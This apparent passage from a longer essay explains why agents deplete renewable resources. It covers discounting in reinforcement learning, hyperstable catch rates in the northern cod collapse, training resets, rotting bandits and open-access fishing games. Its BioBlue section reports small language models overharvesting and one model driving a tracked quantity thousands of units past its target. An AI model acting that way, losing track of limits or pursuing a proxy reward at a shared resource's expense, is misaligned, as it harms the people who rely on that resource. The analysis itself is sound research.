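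Pitis treats discounting as part of the agent's preferences. The paper starts from seven axioms for rational choice over time. Four are the usual ones for choice under uncertainty. The other three include a requirement that the agent's plans stay consistent as it carries them out and a requirement that events far enough in the future stop mattering. The axioms imply some form of discounting, but γ need not be constant. The weight on the future may depend on the state and the action, and may even exceed 1 for a while.

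Pitis illustrates how a constant γ can be too rigid with a walker on one of three parallel cliff paths, who can jump down a level but never climb back. The walker likes the low path best and the middle one least. These preferences look reasonable, yet no constant γ can reproduce them in a model with one state per path. With γ = 0.9, a model that assigns the correct values to the best plans wrongly ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high one.

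Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting doesn't define a proper goal for tasks that never end. An optimal policy is usually defined as one that gives the highest discounted return from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for every state in a table. Large problems require function approximation, which replaces the table with a compact formula, such as a neural network, that can express only some policies. Often none of those policies is best from every state.

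Suppose the pond has an r of 0.5 a year, the discount rate is 20 percent, and the agent can only choose a fixed share of the stock to take. Starting from a full pond, taking 40 percent a year is worth about 1,010 points, compared with about 730 for taking 20 percent. Starting from 50 fish, taking 40 percent is worth about 143 points, compared with about 187 for taking 20 percent. Which rule is better overall depends on how much weight each starting point gets.

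Naik and colleagues reject weighting by the initial state, because an agent that runs forever may never return to it. If each state's discounted value is instead weighted by the long-run share of time the agent spends there, the total is the average reward divided by (1 − γ). The same policy then maximizes this total for every γ, so the discount factor is only a setting of the algorithm.

Common algorithms don't maximize that total, though. They pick whichever action has the highest discounted value in the current state. Naik and colleagues give the example of a choice, repeated forever, between one point immediately and two points after five steps. With a low γ, the algorithm always takes the single point, although waiting would earn it more per step. Here γ changes which problem the agent solves, as it does in the pond.

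In any problem with finitely many states and actions, raising γ above some threshold ensures that the discounted optimum also maximizes average reward. But that threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance, and Naik and colleagues report that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also describes pushing γ toward 1, and how this can fail over long horizons when the best action is only slightly better than the alternatives. In the slow pond, an agent spares the five-hundredth fish only if γ is above 0.99995, but a γ of 0.99 already secures 96 percent of the maximum catch. The serious error is setting γ below 1/(1 + r), and avoiding it requires at least a rough idea of how fast the source regrows.

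Whether an agent is impatient depends on its reward and discount factor together, relative to how fast the source regrows. According to a result in Pitis's paper, for any optimal behavior that satisfies the axioms and any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some reward function makes that behavior optimal. In the slow pond, if an agent with γ = 0, the most short-sighted setting, immediately receives one point for each fish it lands and 0.99 points for each fish that will be in the water a year later, it will leave 399 fish. An agent with γ = 0.99 that earns points only for its catch leaves the same number.

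An owner who can earn 10 percent elsewhere gains by selling off fish that grow at 5 percent, so anyone who wants the fish to survive has to change what the owner earns from them. But if a designer chose the discount factor γ only to keep training stable, nobody gains when the agent empties the pond, and the designer should fix the objective. Designers do not always keep these two uses of discounting separate. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* studies learning when the discount factor in the algorithm differs from the one in the objective.

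Depletion alone doesn't show that discounting caused it. A training episode that ends before the shortage has a similar effect at any γ, and groups of language models sharing a resource can resemble impatient optimizers even though no one set a discount factor for the task. The better test is to vary γ, or the length of a time step, and hold everything else fixed. If the agent still empties the pond when its horizon is many times longer than the fish need to regrow, discounting isn't the cause.

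## When measurements hide the decline: the northern cod

Even a patient agent needs to know how many fish are in the pond to follow the escapement rule. It can't see most of them, but it can estimate the stock from how easily it catches them. This method can fail badly. It may have contributed to the collapse of Canada's northern cod, although scientists still disagree about how much.

### Catch rates as a way of counting fish

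Fisheries scientists call the measure catch per unit effort, or CPUE. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, give its most direct form as a year's total catch divided by the year's total effort, for example tonnes of fish per hour of trawling. A common model of how it relates to the stock is:

CPUE = a × biomass^b

Biomass is the total weight of the stock. The constant a reflects how good the fleet is at catching fish, and b determines how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If b is 1, halving the stock halves the catch rate. If b is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, a pattern called hyperstability.

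| Stock left | Catch rate if b = 1 | Catch rate if b = 0.53 | Catch rate if b = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 87% |
| 25% | 25% | 48% | 76% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 55% |

Schooling is one cause. Suppose the pond's fish gather in a single school that takes up less room as their number falls. The school stays just as dense, so an agent that can find it catches as many fish per hour as before, and b is close to 0. If the fish spread evenly through the pond however few they are, b is 1. An agent that cast its net at random spots would notice the school shrinking because more of its casts would come up empty, but an agent trying to catch fish has no reason to cast outside the school.

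Hyperstability also makes harvesting a share of the stock much less safe. Suppose an agent fishes the pond with r = 0.5 for the same number of days every year and catches 120 fish when the stock is 600. If b is 1, it always takes a safe 20 percent. If b is 0.5, it takes 20 percent of 600 fish but 40 percent of 150, and the pond now has a collapse threshold at about 126 fish. Fishing a quarter more days would raise the lasting catch to its maximum if b is 1, but if b is 0.5, the catch would exceed regrowth at every stock level and the fish would slowly run out.

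### From the 200-mile zone to the moratorium

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. For centuries people caught them only in shallow water, so the many cod that wintered in deep water were safe there. That protection ended in the 1950s, when European trawlers found the dense winter schools (Lilly, Brattey and colleagues, 2005, *Évaluation du stock de morue (Gadus morhua) dans les divisions 2J3KL*). Landings rose from 360,000 tonnes in 1959 to 810,000 in 1968, then fell to 140,000 in 1978. Scientists later estimated that the biomass of cod aged three and over had dropped from about 3 million tonnes in 1962 to 500,000 in 1978.

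In 1977 Canada declared a 200-mile fishing zone, which excluded most foreign boats and made the country close to a sole owner of the stock. The stock began to grow again. But Canada also subsidized its own fleet, which continued the overfishing, according to *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021). *Northern Cod*, a 2005 report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, says the number of registered inshore fishermen in Newfoundland and Labrador rose from 14,000 in 1975 to 34,000 in 1980. By the mid-1980s boats were landing around 250,000 tonnes a year. The quota for 1988 was 266,000 tonnes, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026), a summary of a news article.

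These quotas depended on estimates of the stock, which scientists made by working backward from the ages of the fish in the catch. For example, an eight-year-old cod landed in 1985 must have been in the water as a three-year-old in 1980. The method gives little information about fish that boats have yet to catch, so for the latest years scientists had to adjust the results to match the fleet's catch rates and a trawl survey by research vessels.

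In 1988 and 1989, the scientists assessing the northern cod stock realized that they had overestimated it for several years and that boats had been taking a larger share of it than intended. The government cut the quotas, but not enough to stop that share from rising.

Lilly and colleagues report that northern cod landings from fixed gear, such as traps and gillnets, reached 117,000 tonnes in 1990, above their previous peak in 1982. Much of the increase since 1986 came from gillnetters moving to grounds farther offshore, so it was poor evidence of more fish. These landings fell to 61,000 tonnes in 1991. The research survey index also fell steeply, and in July 1992 Canada declared a moratorium on directed cod fishing, which the fisheries department initially expected to last two years.

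### Rising catch rates in the Bonavista corridor

*Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (Rose and Kulka, 1999) provides the best evidence of hyperstability in this fishery. It compares records kept by observers on fishing boats with acoustic surveys, which estimate fish numbers from sound echoes. The study centers on the Bonavista corridor, a route cod follow across the continental shelf off northeast Newfoundland.

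The cod biomass in the corridor fell from over 450,000 tonnes in 1990 to under 25,000 in 1993. The area with enough fish for commercial trawling shrank from 1,250 square kilometers to under 100 by 1992. Yet catch rates there rose after 1989, because the remaining fish were packed together and the boats concentrated on them.

Rose and Kulka also fitted the CPUE model to the density of fish where the boats were working, and found a b of 0.53. At that value, a halved catch rate would mean that local density had fallen to about 27 percent of its earlier level, but anyone who assumed that catch rates were proportional to density would conclude that half the fish were left.

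Even this understates the problem, because a stock can shrink a long way before the density inside its schools drops at all. With any positive value of b, the catch rate can rise while the stock falls only if a increases, which happens when fish crowd into a small area that the fleet already knows. However, the corridor was only one part of the stock's range, and its figures depend partly on fish moving in and out.

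### Did the catch rates cause the collapse?

Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, tested the popular explanation that scientists supported quotas that were far too high because they trusted the fleet's catch rates. Shelton re-estimated the past stock from the research survey alone and also tried other assumptions about how catch rates relate to stock size. Catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship was a significant factor in the collapse.

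This is compatible with Rose and Kulka's results. The rise in catch rates they documented came after 1989, when scientists had already recognized the overestimate. Hyperstability is therefore a better explanation for how boats could keep filling their nets as the stock shrank than for the high quotas of the mid-1980s.

The research survey may have been misleading too. *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod* (Winters and Brattey, 1998) compares two assessments of the stock. In the official one, made in 1991, the stock had been fairly stable since 1985, but in a later reanalysis it had fallen by about 75 percent. For the reanalysis to be right, the survey trawls must have become about three times as efficient between 1987 and 1991, although the crews used standard gear and followed the same procedures. This could have happened if more of the cod had moved into the survey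 area or closer to the seabed, where the trawls could reach them, but Winters and Brattey thought it unlikely.

### Overfishing, cold water or fish that moved

The timing of the cod's decline depends on whether the survey was accurate. If it overestimated the stock in the late 1980s, fishing could have reduced the stock steadily since the middle of the decade. If it was accurate, a very large number of cod disappeared within a few years, more than the recorded catches can account for.

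Winters and Brattey rejected the first account, which they called the mismanagement hypothesis. They relied mainly on catch rates from cod traps, which fishers set at a limited number of places along the shore, so effort changes little from year to year. These catch rates rose between 1986 and 1991 and agreed well with the official assessment. The early trap records were patchy, though, and gillnet catch rates dropped sharply in 1991, perhaps because of heavy ice. Traps also catch only cod that come to shore to feed, so their catch rates might have been hyperstable as well.

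Other evidence suggests that fishing was not the only cause. The early 1990s were exceptionally cold, many species with no commercial value declined at the same time, and the survey index for cod kept falling for about two years after the moratorium. Cold water probably didn't kill many cod directly, but Lilly and colleagues say it may have shortened their feeding season and left them too thin to survive. In an online comment, the biologist Jeffrey Hutchings objects to treating the cold as the explanation, pointing out that the fishery had survived equally cold periods earlier in its 500 years.

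Unrecorded catches could account for some of the missing fish. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse*, studied six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993. They found no drop in the number of young fish joining the stocks before the collapses, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20 percent drop. But more young cod died when fishing pressure on the adults was high, as would be expected if crews were throwing small fish overboard dead, although this doesn't prove that they were.

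Some scientists suspected that the cod were still alive and had begun to spend the winter inshore, outside the survey area. Winters and Brattey considered this possible in 1998, because test fisheries near the coast had higher catch rates than a normal commercial season. But Lilly and colleagues later estimated that there were only about 22,000 tonnes of spawning cod that year in the area where most of the resident inshore fish lived, far too few to account for the missing stock.

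The cod may also have moved south. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) conclude in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* that the cod really did shift south in the early 1990s, and didn't just appear to because boats were emptying one local population after another. Other researchers found no sign of a shift. If it did happen, environment and fishing are hard to separate as causes of the decline, because the shift may have brought the remaining cod within easier reach of the fleet.

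Government scientists allow for both unrecorded catches and natural deaths. *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model in which true catches from 1983 to 1991 can be up to 1.5 times the reported landings. The model also assumes a burst of natural deaths between 1991 and 1994. During that burst, only about 13 percent of the oldest cod would survive a year even without fishing, compared with 70 percent normally. The modelers included the burst partly to reduce uncertainty in their projections, so it isn't independent evidence that one occurred.

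Lilly and colleagues think fishing was clearly the main cause of the long decline in the second half of the twentieth century. But they call it "somewhat a matter of faith" to blame fishing alone for the final collapse, because so little is known about discarded fish. That reading seems fair. Heavy fishing had left the stock much smaller and so more vulnerable to whatever happened in the early 1990s, much as a quota of 120 leaves the pond vulnerable to a single outbreak of disease.

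### Why the quotas stayed too high

Better measurements might not have been enough, since the government's first cuts were too small even after its scientists discovered the overestimate. In 1997 the Fisheries Resource Conservation Council, a Canadian advisory body, blamed industry pressure and politicians' failure to act on the warnings, as well as the overestimate. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, recalls that the dispute over the cod raised "troubling questions about political influence" on scientific advice.

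Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argue in their 1993 essay *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* that this kind of pressure is normal. They describe a ratchet in which a run of good years encourages people to buy boats and build processing plants. When ordinary years return, jobs and loans depend on the larger industry, so the government subsidizes it instead of letting it shrink, and the industry overfishes. Canada's expansion after 1977 fits this pattern well.

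Uncertainty makes the pressure harder to resist. Fish stocks vary so much naturally that early overfishing looks like ordinary bad luck, and nobody can run a controlled experiment on an ocean. Cutting the catch as a precaution costs money immediately, while the benefits are uncertain and come later. Even finding the maximum sustainable yield is risky. In the pond, the yield peaks at a stock of 500, but an agent that has never let the stock fall below 600 has seen only that smaller stocks regrow faster. It can't locate the peak without fishing past it. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that people cannot achieve sustainable use without overexploiting the resource first.

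They also go too far in calling overexploitation inevitable. They themselves note that Pacific salmon did well after managers let more fish spawn, though favorable ocean conditions probably helped.

The maximum sustainable yield has itself been a troublesome goal. Peter Larkin, a fisheries scientist, argued in 1977 that managers could not sustain a maximum calculated from past catches. They had never fully controlled how much people fished, where, or with what equipment, and pursuing the maximum had wiped out some local stocks of cod, herring and salmon. Carmel Finley's history *All the Fish in the Sea* (2011) traces the idea to politics more than to science. On Finley's account, the United States promoted it while trying to protect its tuna and salmon fisheries and keep other countries, particularly Japan, out of its waters. Because the doctrine treated uncaught fish as waste, the maximum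 became a target instead of a limit.

### The reopenings

The moratorium lasted 32 years, but it was interrupted in 1998, when the government reopened the inshore fishery to small boats. Hutchings attributes the reopening to pressure from the fishing union. Lilly and colleagues estimate that by 2001 the boats were removing about 35 percent of the cod in the central inshore area each year, and that the spawning stock there fell from 22,000 tonnes in 1998 to 7,000 in 2003, when the government closed the fishery again. Catch rates in the test fisheries followed this decline reasonably well, but they were much less useful for judging how many fish there had been at the start.

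The cod stock grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, then stayed roughly level until 2024. That year the government lifted the moratorium, after scientists had revised both the assessment model and the limit below which the stock counts as critical. The stock's change in status therefore owed much to these revisions. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) acknowledges that successive revisions have tended to improve the stock's apparent status by more than the growth in biomass justifies.

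The stock then did grow. The assessment estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, up from 338,000 two years earlier, with a 70 percent probability that it is in the official "healthy zone". In June 2026, the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the commercial quota would rise from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, had recommended keeping total catches at the previous season's limit of 42,867 tonnes, partly because nobody fully monitors recreational fishing.

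The measurements still have problems. Scientists estimate how heavily people are fishing partly by tagging cod and counting the tags that fishers send back. Catches have risen recently but tag returns have not, so estimates from the tags show lighter fishing than the landings and surveys do, and nobody knows why. For now, scientists have removed the tagging data since 2020 from the model, which made its estimates more stable but did not explain the conflict.

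The risk is still much lower than in the 1980s. Fishing has killed less than about 5 percent of the adult cod each year since 2004, and the new quota is part of a planned total harvest of 12 percent. If boats took about 64,000 tonnes a year, the assessment gives a 44 percent chance that the stock would be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5 percent chance that it would be back in the critical zone. With no fishing, those chances are 21 and 1 percent.

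### How skill spoils the measurement

A catch rate can hold up because the fish crowd together or because the fleet improves. During the 1980s Canadian boats gained more powerful engines, electronic navigation and better fish-finding equipment, all of which increased *a* in the CPUE equation.

With b at 0.53, a stock that shrinks by 10 percent a year lowers the catch rate by only about 5.4 percent a year. A fleet that becomes 5.7 percent more effective each year cancels this out. After ten years its catch rate is unchanged, but only about 35 percent of the fish are left.

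This is a particular problem for agents that learn by trial and error, because they are trained to get more reward from each action. If the reward per action holds steady, the source may be healthy, or the agent may be improving just fast enough to hide the source's decline. The agent can't tell which from its rewards alone. A company may have a similar problem if it judges its users' interest by the time each remaining user spends on its app.

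To separate the two, someone has to measure the stock by a method that stays the same, such as hauling the same net for the same time at randomly chosen places, including places where nobody expects fish. Most of those hauls would be a waste of time for an agent that earns a point per fish, so it will learn to skip them unless its designer rewards it for an accurate count.

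## How training can hide the damage from a single learner

An agent may learn to empty the pond even if it is patient, has the pond to itself and can count the fish accurately. It learns by trial and error, so it learns only about consequences that arrive during training and that it can connect to its own actions.

### A shortage that arrives decades later

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward. It is hard in the pond because overfishing increases the catch immediately and reduces it only later. When a quota of 130 empties a pond of 600 fish, all 43 years of full catches contribute to the shortage, even though each looks like a success.

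Many algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from each state, and correct each estimate using the one for the next state. In the simplest version, the first collapse lowers only the estimate for the last year with fish. The second collapse lowers the estimate for the year before that, so the agent has to empty about 40 ponds before the estimate for the first year falls. Faster methods also need some evidence of the shortage.

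The agent must also be able to tell the years apart, which it can't do from a catch that never changes. Remembering past catches would help only by letting it count the years.

### A pond that refills for free

Most training resets the environment before the shortage appears. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, report that the environment is usually reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. For an agent that acts once a day, even 1,000 steps cover less than three years of that 43-year decline.

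Resets can also make depletion the best policy. Suppose the pond with r = 0.5 and room for 1,000 fish starts each ten-year training episode full, and the agent counts all catches equally. The best policy takes 500 fish in the first year, 125 in each of the next eight, and all 625 remaining fish in the tenth. Leaving any of them would earn the agent nothing, since the reset restores the stock to 1,000 regardless.

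| Policy | Catch over 20 years, with a reset after year 10 | Catch over 20 years, no reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empties the pond in year 10 | 4,250 | 2,125 |
| Always leaves 500 fish | 3,250 | 2,875 |

Emptying the pond earns about 30 percent more than the more careful policy when there are resets. Without resets, the policy that empties the pond catches nothing after year 10, and the more careful policy overtakes it in total catch in year 15.

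The agent can time the final harvest only if it knows what year it is. If it doesn't know, and must leave the same number of fish every year, the best number to leave is 389 in a ten-year episode and zero in a three-year episode. A discount rate of 11 percent would also make 389 the best number.

Resets at random times work much like discounting too. Suppose each step has a probability ε of ending in a reset. A spared fish then benefits the agent only if no reset comes first, so the escapement rule becomes

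f′(s*) = 1/(γ(1 − ε))

In the slow pond, where r is 0.05, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards leaves 399 fish if resets come every 100 steps on average, and none if they come every 20. This is true even if the agent also counts the rewards it earns after a reset, because the reset restores the pond no matter how many fish the agent left.

A designer can remove the incentive by crediting the agent at the end of each episode with the estimated future value of the fish still in the pond. But that estimate may be poor if the agent has rarely encountered a nearly empty pond. The fishing agent that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained strayed furthest from the optimal quotas at very large stocks, which its simulations seldom reached. Starting episodes at many stock levels should help.

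### Experiments with no way back

A learning agent has to try actions whose results it doesn't know, and in the pond that needs at least 200 fish to survive, a single try can wipe out the fish. Suppose the agent normally keeps the stock at 600, but once in every 100 steps it tries a random harvest, anywhere from no fish to all of them. A third of those harvests leave fewer than 200 fish, so the agent will destroy the pond after about 300 steps on average, and training often takes millions of steps.

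An agent that overfishes a simulated pond can learn from the collapse because the next reset restores the fish, but in a real pond the fish would be gone by the time it learned. Sharma and colleagues call an environment reversible if the agent can get from any state to any other. Their example of an irreversible step is a robot arm pushing an object out of the arm's reach.

Removing resets from training would expose the agent to the full consequences of its actions, but it also makes learning harder. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four standard algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets, in ten runs of 3 million steps each. In three of the tasks, no algorithm learned to perform reasonably well in most runs. When they added rare random resets, three of the algorithms beat random movement in a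 swimming task by roughly 5 to 15 times the margin they had managed without resets.

Wan and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the robot could always recover, so irreversible damage didn't cause these failures. In the task where the robot had to stand up, it spent long periods stuck in a low position without resets. In the swimming task, one of the angles the agent observed kept drifting to values it had never seen. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that learning without resets can be much easier in an environment that is more random or is arranged to favor the learner.

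Wan and colleagues also tested tasks in which a fall triggered a reset and subtracted 10 points from the agent's reward, but rewards after the reset still counted. Agents trained this way earned more than agents trained in ordinary episodes by accepting more falls in exchange for higher rewards. Similarly, if someone will restock an empty pond for a fee, an agent may learn to treat the fee as a cost of fishing. In the tests, raising the penalty reduced the number of resets and sometimes even increased the total reward.

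### Bandits whose payoffs change with use

The multi-armed bandit is a simpler learning problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. In the standard version an arm's average payoff never changes, so the agent can't damage anything.

Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, study arms that wear out, such as an advertisement that becomes less effective each time a person sees it. The average payoff of arm i on its nth pull is μᵢ(n), and the rule is that

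μᵢ(n + 1) ≤ μᵢ(n)

In one of their tests, the first arm's average reward is always 0.5. The second arm's is 1 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 after that. Over 30,000 pulls, the best plan is to pull the second arm 7,500 times and then switch to the first, for an expected total reward of 18,750.

A standard algorithm called UCB1 handles this badly. It picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, plus a bonus for arms it has seldom tried. After 7,500 good pulls, the second arm has an average of about 1, and it would take another 37,500 pulls at 0.4 to lower that to 0.5. The run ends long before then. UCB1 occasionally returns to the first arm because of the bonus, but it uses most of its remaining pulls on the worse arm.

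Levine and colleagues correct for this by discarding old rewards. Their algorithm pulls every arm M times, then always chooses the arm with the highest average reward over its own last M pulls. With K arms and T pulls, its expected loss relative to the best possible sequence of pulls grows no faster than K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so the expected loss per pull approaches zero as T grows. In the two-arm test, a version that doesn't need to know T in advance beat UCB1 and two algorithms designed for changing payoffs in all 100 simulated runs.

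Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, improved the bound to √(KT), again apart from a logarithmic factor. Their algorithm compares recent averages over longer and longer windows and drops any arm that is clearly worse. If a run becomes 100 times longer, the earlier bound grows about 22-fold and the new one only tenfold. The new bound is nearly the best possible for ordinary bandits, so wear makes learning only a little harder.

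However, rotting arms never recover, so they resemble coal seams more than ponds. Leaving one alone gains nothing, and an agent that knows the rewards does best by always taking the highest one available. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) shows that this strategy is no longer best if another arm loses value with time. Suppose one arm gives 10 once, whenever the agent pulls it, and another gives 8 today and nothing tomorrow. Over the two days, the agent gets 10 if it takes the 10 first and 18 if it takes the 8 first.

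In other models, the arms recover. *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) proposes one in which an arm's reward depends on the time since the agent last pulled it. If two arms give about the same reward now, but one arm's reward will double if the agent waits, the agent should pull the other arm first.

In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) also track how heavily the agent has used each arm. Each pull adds to a person's satiation with an item, and a fixed share of the satiation remains at the next step. The payoff is the item's base value minus an amount proportional to the satiation.

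Suppose a new song earns 7 points the first time a listener hears it, then 5 and 4 if it is played twice more in a row. An older song earns 4. An agent that always picks the higher payoff plays the new song twice and then faces a tie at 4 points, so it earns 16 in total. Playing the older song second lets the new song's value recover to 6, which brings the total to 7 + 4 + 6 = 17.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm first plays each arm many times in a row to estimate how quickly people tire of it and recover, then uses the estimates to plan several pulls ahead. Its guarantee resembles Levine and colleagues', with a loss that grows roughly as T^(2/3). But the guarantee compares the algorithm with the best plan for the next few pulls, starting from whatever satiation the algorithm has already caused. An algorithm can therefore wear out every arm and still do well on this measure if it then makes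 good use of them. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder's guarantee works the same way. Ignoring the earlier damage is fairly harmless in these two models, because an arm always recovers if the agent leaves it alone. If a source has a collapse threshold, the damage could be permanent.

### Learners that found restraint

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues' fishing agent learned to leave enough fish, even though it trained in episodes with resets. The researchers also gave their algorithm a harder test of foresight, in which it had to manage an ecosystem near a tipping point. Environmental pressure rises steadily, and if it passes about 0.215 (in arbitrary units), the ecosystem drops abruptly to a poor state. To restore it, the manager has to reduce the pressure to about 0.165. The manager earns more when the ecosystem is in better condition but pays to reduce the pressure, and doubling the effort in any one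 step quadruples the cost.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the trained agent with a simple rule that exactly canceled the yearly rise in pressure. The rule kept the ecosystem close to the threshold, and random shocks eventually pushed it over in most runs. The agent spent much more at the start, which moved the ecosystem slightly further from the threshold. Its rewards were lower at first but overtook the rule's by about step 200. It abandoned the ecosystem in only 3 of 100 runs.

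A learner can discover a policy that pays off only after a long delay, as one did in a simulator where it could cause many collapses and start again after each one. Resets tend to hide the damage when they come before the shortage, and to help the agent learn about it when they come after.

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) found some restraint without resets. Thousands of simulated foragers evolved for a million steps in a world where food grew faster near other food. The foragers earned no reward. They reproduced if they kept their energy high enough and died if it fell too low.

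The researchers then tested 50 of the evolved agents one at a time, with regrowth switched off. Nine ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce, which makes sense in a world where dense patches regrow fastest. Most of the others did not adjust this way. The result also comes from a favorable case, since three of the five worlds the researchers started collapsed after several generations.

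### Language models harvesting alone

A language model can manage a stock without any training on it, by reading the rules and the record of its previous actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed a renewable food supply in ten separate trials of 100 steps. It could see the stock at every step, along with its full history of harvests and rewards. After each harvest the stock regrew according to

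next stock = (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1, up to a maximum of 20

At least one unit always grows back, even when the stock is empty, so no mistake is permanent. Regrowth is greatest when the stock is high, and a model that lets the stock reach 20 can then take 5 units at every step without reducing it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o mini usually let the stock reach the maximum and then took too little. In one trial it ended up repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stayed at 20, averaging 3 units a step when it could have had 5. Pihlakas and Kuriakose didn't publish average scores, so it's hard to tell how much either model lost.

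They also tested homeostasis, keeping a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. The models gained a point for each unit they added but lost ten points for each unit of deviation once the level was more than 10 units from its target. Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one of them far too high. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini raised its additions by about five units at a time until the level was almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. By then it gained about 300 points from a typical addition and lost more than 100,000 to the penalty.

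A model that was maximizing its reward would have stopped, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer. They also suggest that the models may have continued the pattern of their recent actions, which fits the steadily rising additions and the 2, 3, 4 cycle better. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations. BioBlue is therefore decent evidence that these older models could lose track of a limit over a long task, but weak evidence that pursuing reward made them do it.

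## Why several agents deplete what one would keep

A lone agent collects the whole benefit of any fish it spares, but a second agent can take part of that benefit. Suppose the pond has r = 0.5, so a spared fish becomes at most 1.5 fish by next year, and each of two agents expects that they will then clear the pond and split the catch evenly. An agent that spares a fish can expect to land at most 0.75 of one next year, so it should take the fish now, however patient it is. With ten agents, it could expect at most 0.15.

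### Fishing until the profit is gone

A common-pool resource is under open access when anyone may harvest it without limit. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) gives the standard account of the result. A sole owner of a fishery adds a boat only if the fleet's total catch rises by enough to pay for it. Newcomers to an open fishery consider only their own profit. Each can expect about the same catch as everyone else, so boats keep joining as long as the average boat is profitable, even though the existing boats would have caught many of the newcomers' fish. Boats stop joining when the profit is gone, and the resources of the sea then "yield no economic rent", meaning no income beyond the cost of fishing.

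Suppose again that catching a fish costs a quarter of its price when the pond is full, and that this cost doubles each time the stock halves. In the pond with r = 0.5 and room for 1,000 fish, a sole owner who ignores discounting would do best to hold the stock at 625 and catch about 117 fish a year, for an annual profit equal to the price of 70 fish. Under open access, boats keep arriving until the stock falls to 250. Together they then fish twice as hard as the owner would, but catch only 94 fish a year and make no profit.

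By the early 1950s, lobster landings on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, hadn't risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially.

Fishing costs can protect both owned and open fisheries. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2018) find in *Harvesting the Commons* that even an unmanaged commons is safe from destruction if the population of harvesters is small relative to harvesting costs.

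### Two patient rivals

Gordon's newcomers look only at current profit. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, studied two rivals who plan ahead. Both know how the fish grow, both can see the stock, and each maximizes its own discounted reward over an endless future. The fish grow according to

next stock = (what the two agents leave)^α

where the stock is a fraction of its unharvested level. With α = 0.5, leaving 25 percent produces a stock of 50 percent next season. Each agent's reward is the logarithm of its catch, so every doubling of the catch is worth the same and a season with almost no fish is a disaster. This removes the temptation to take everything at once, which a reward of one point per fish creates.

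Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, work through the solution. It comes down to a ratio that every agent wants between its own catch and what is left in the water:

own catch / fish left = (1 − γα)/γα

With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the ratio is about 1.105. For a sole owner, the catch and the fish left make up the whole stock, so the owner leaves γα, or 47.5 percent. When two rivals each take 1.105 times what is left, they leave only 1/(1 + 2 × 1.105), or about 31 percent. The same arithmetic works for larger groups:

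| Agents | Share of stock left each season | Lasting total catch | Lasting catch per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.5% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 21.4% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 17.8% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.8% |

The catches are percentages of the unharvested stock. With α = 0.5, the stock settles at a fraction of its unharvested level equal to the share left after each harvest, so two rivals end up taking 69 percent of a small stock, while the owner took 52.5 percent of a larger one. If the rivals take over a stock that a sole owner has managed, they catch more than the owner did in the first two seasons and less from the third on.

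The rivals deplete the stock even though neither is impatient or misinformed, because when one leaves extra fish, the other sees a larger stock next season and takes about 34 percent of the increase. Amir and Nannerup show that if both agents have to commit at the start to a fixed schedule of catches for every future season, they choose the same total harvest as a sole owner. The rival then can't respond to a larger stock by catching more, so an agent that spares fish can take all of the resulting increase itself. This result depends on the stock being predictable and on the rivals not competing in other ways, such as by selling in the same market.

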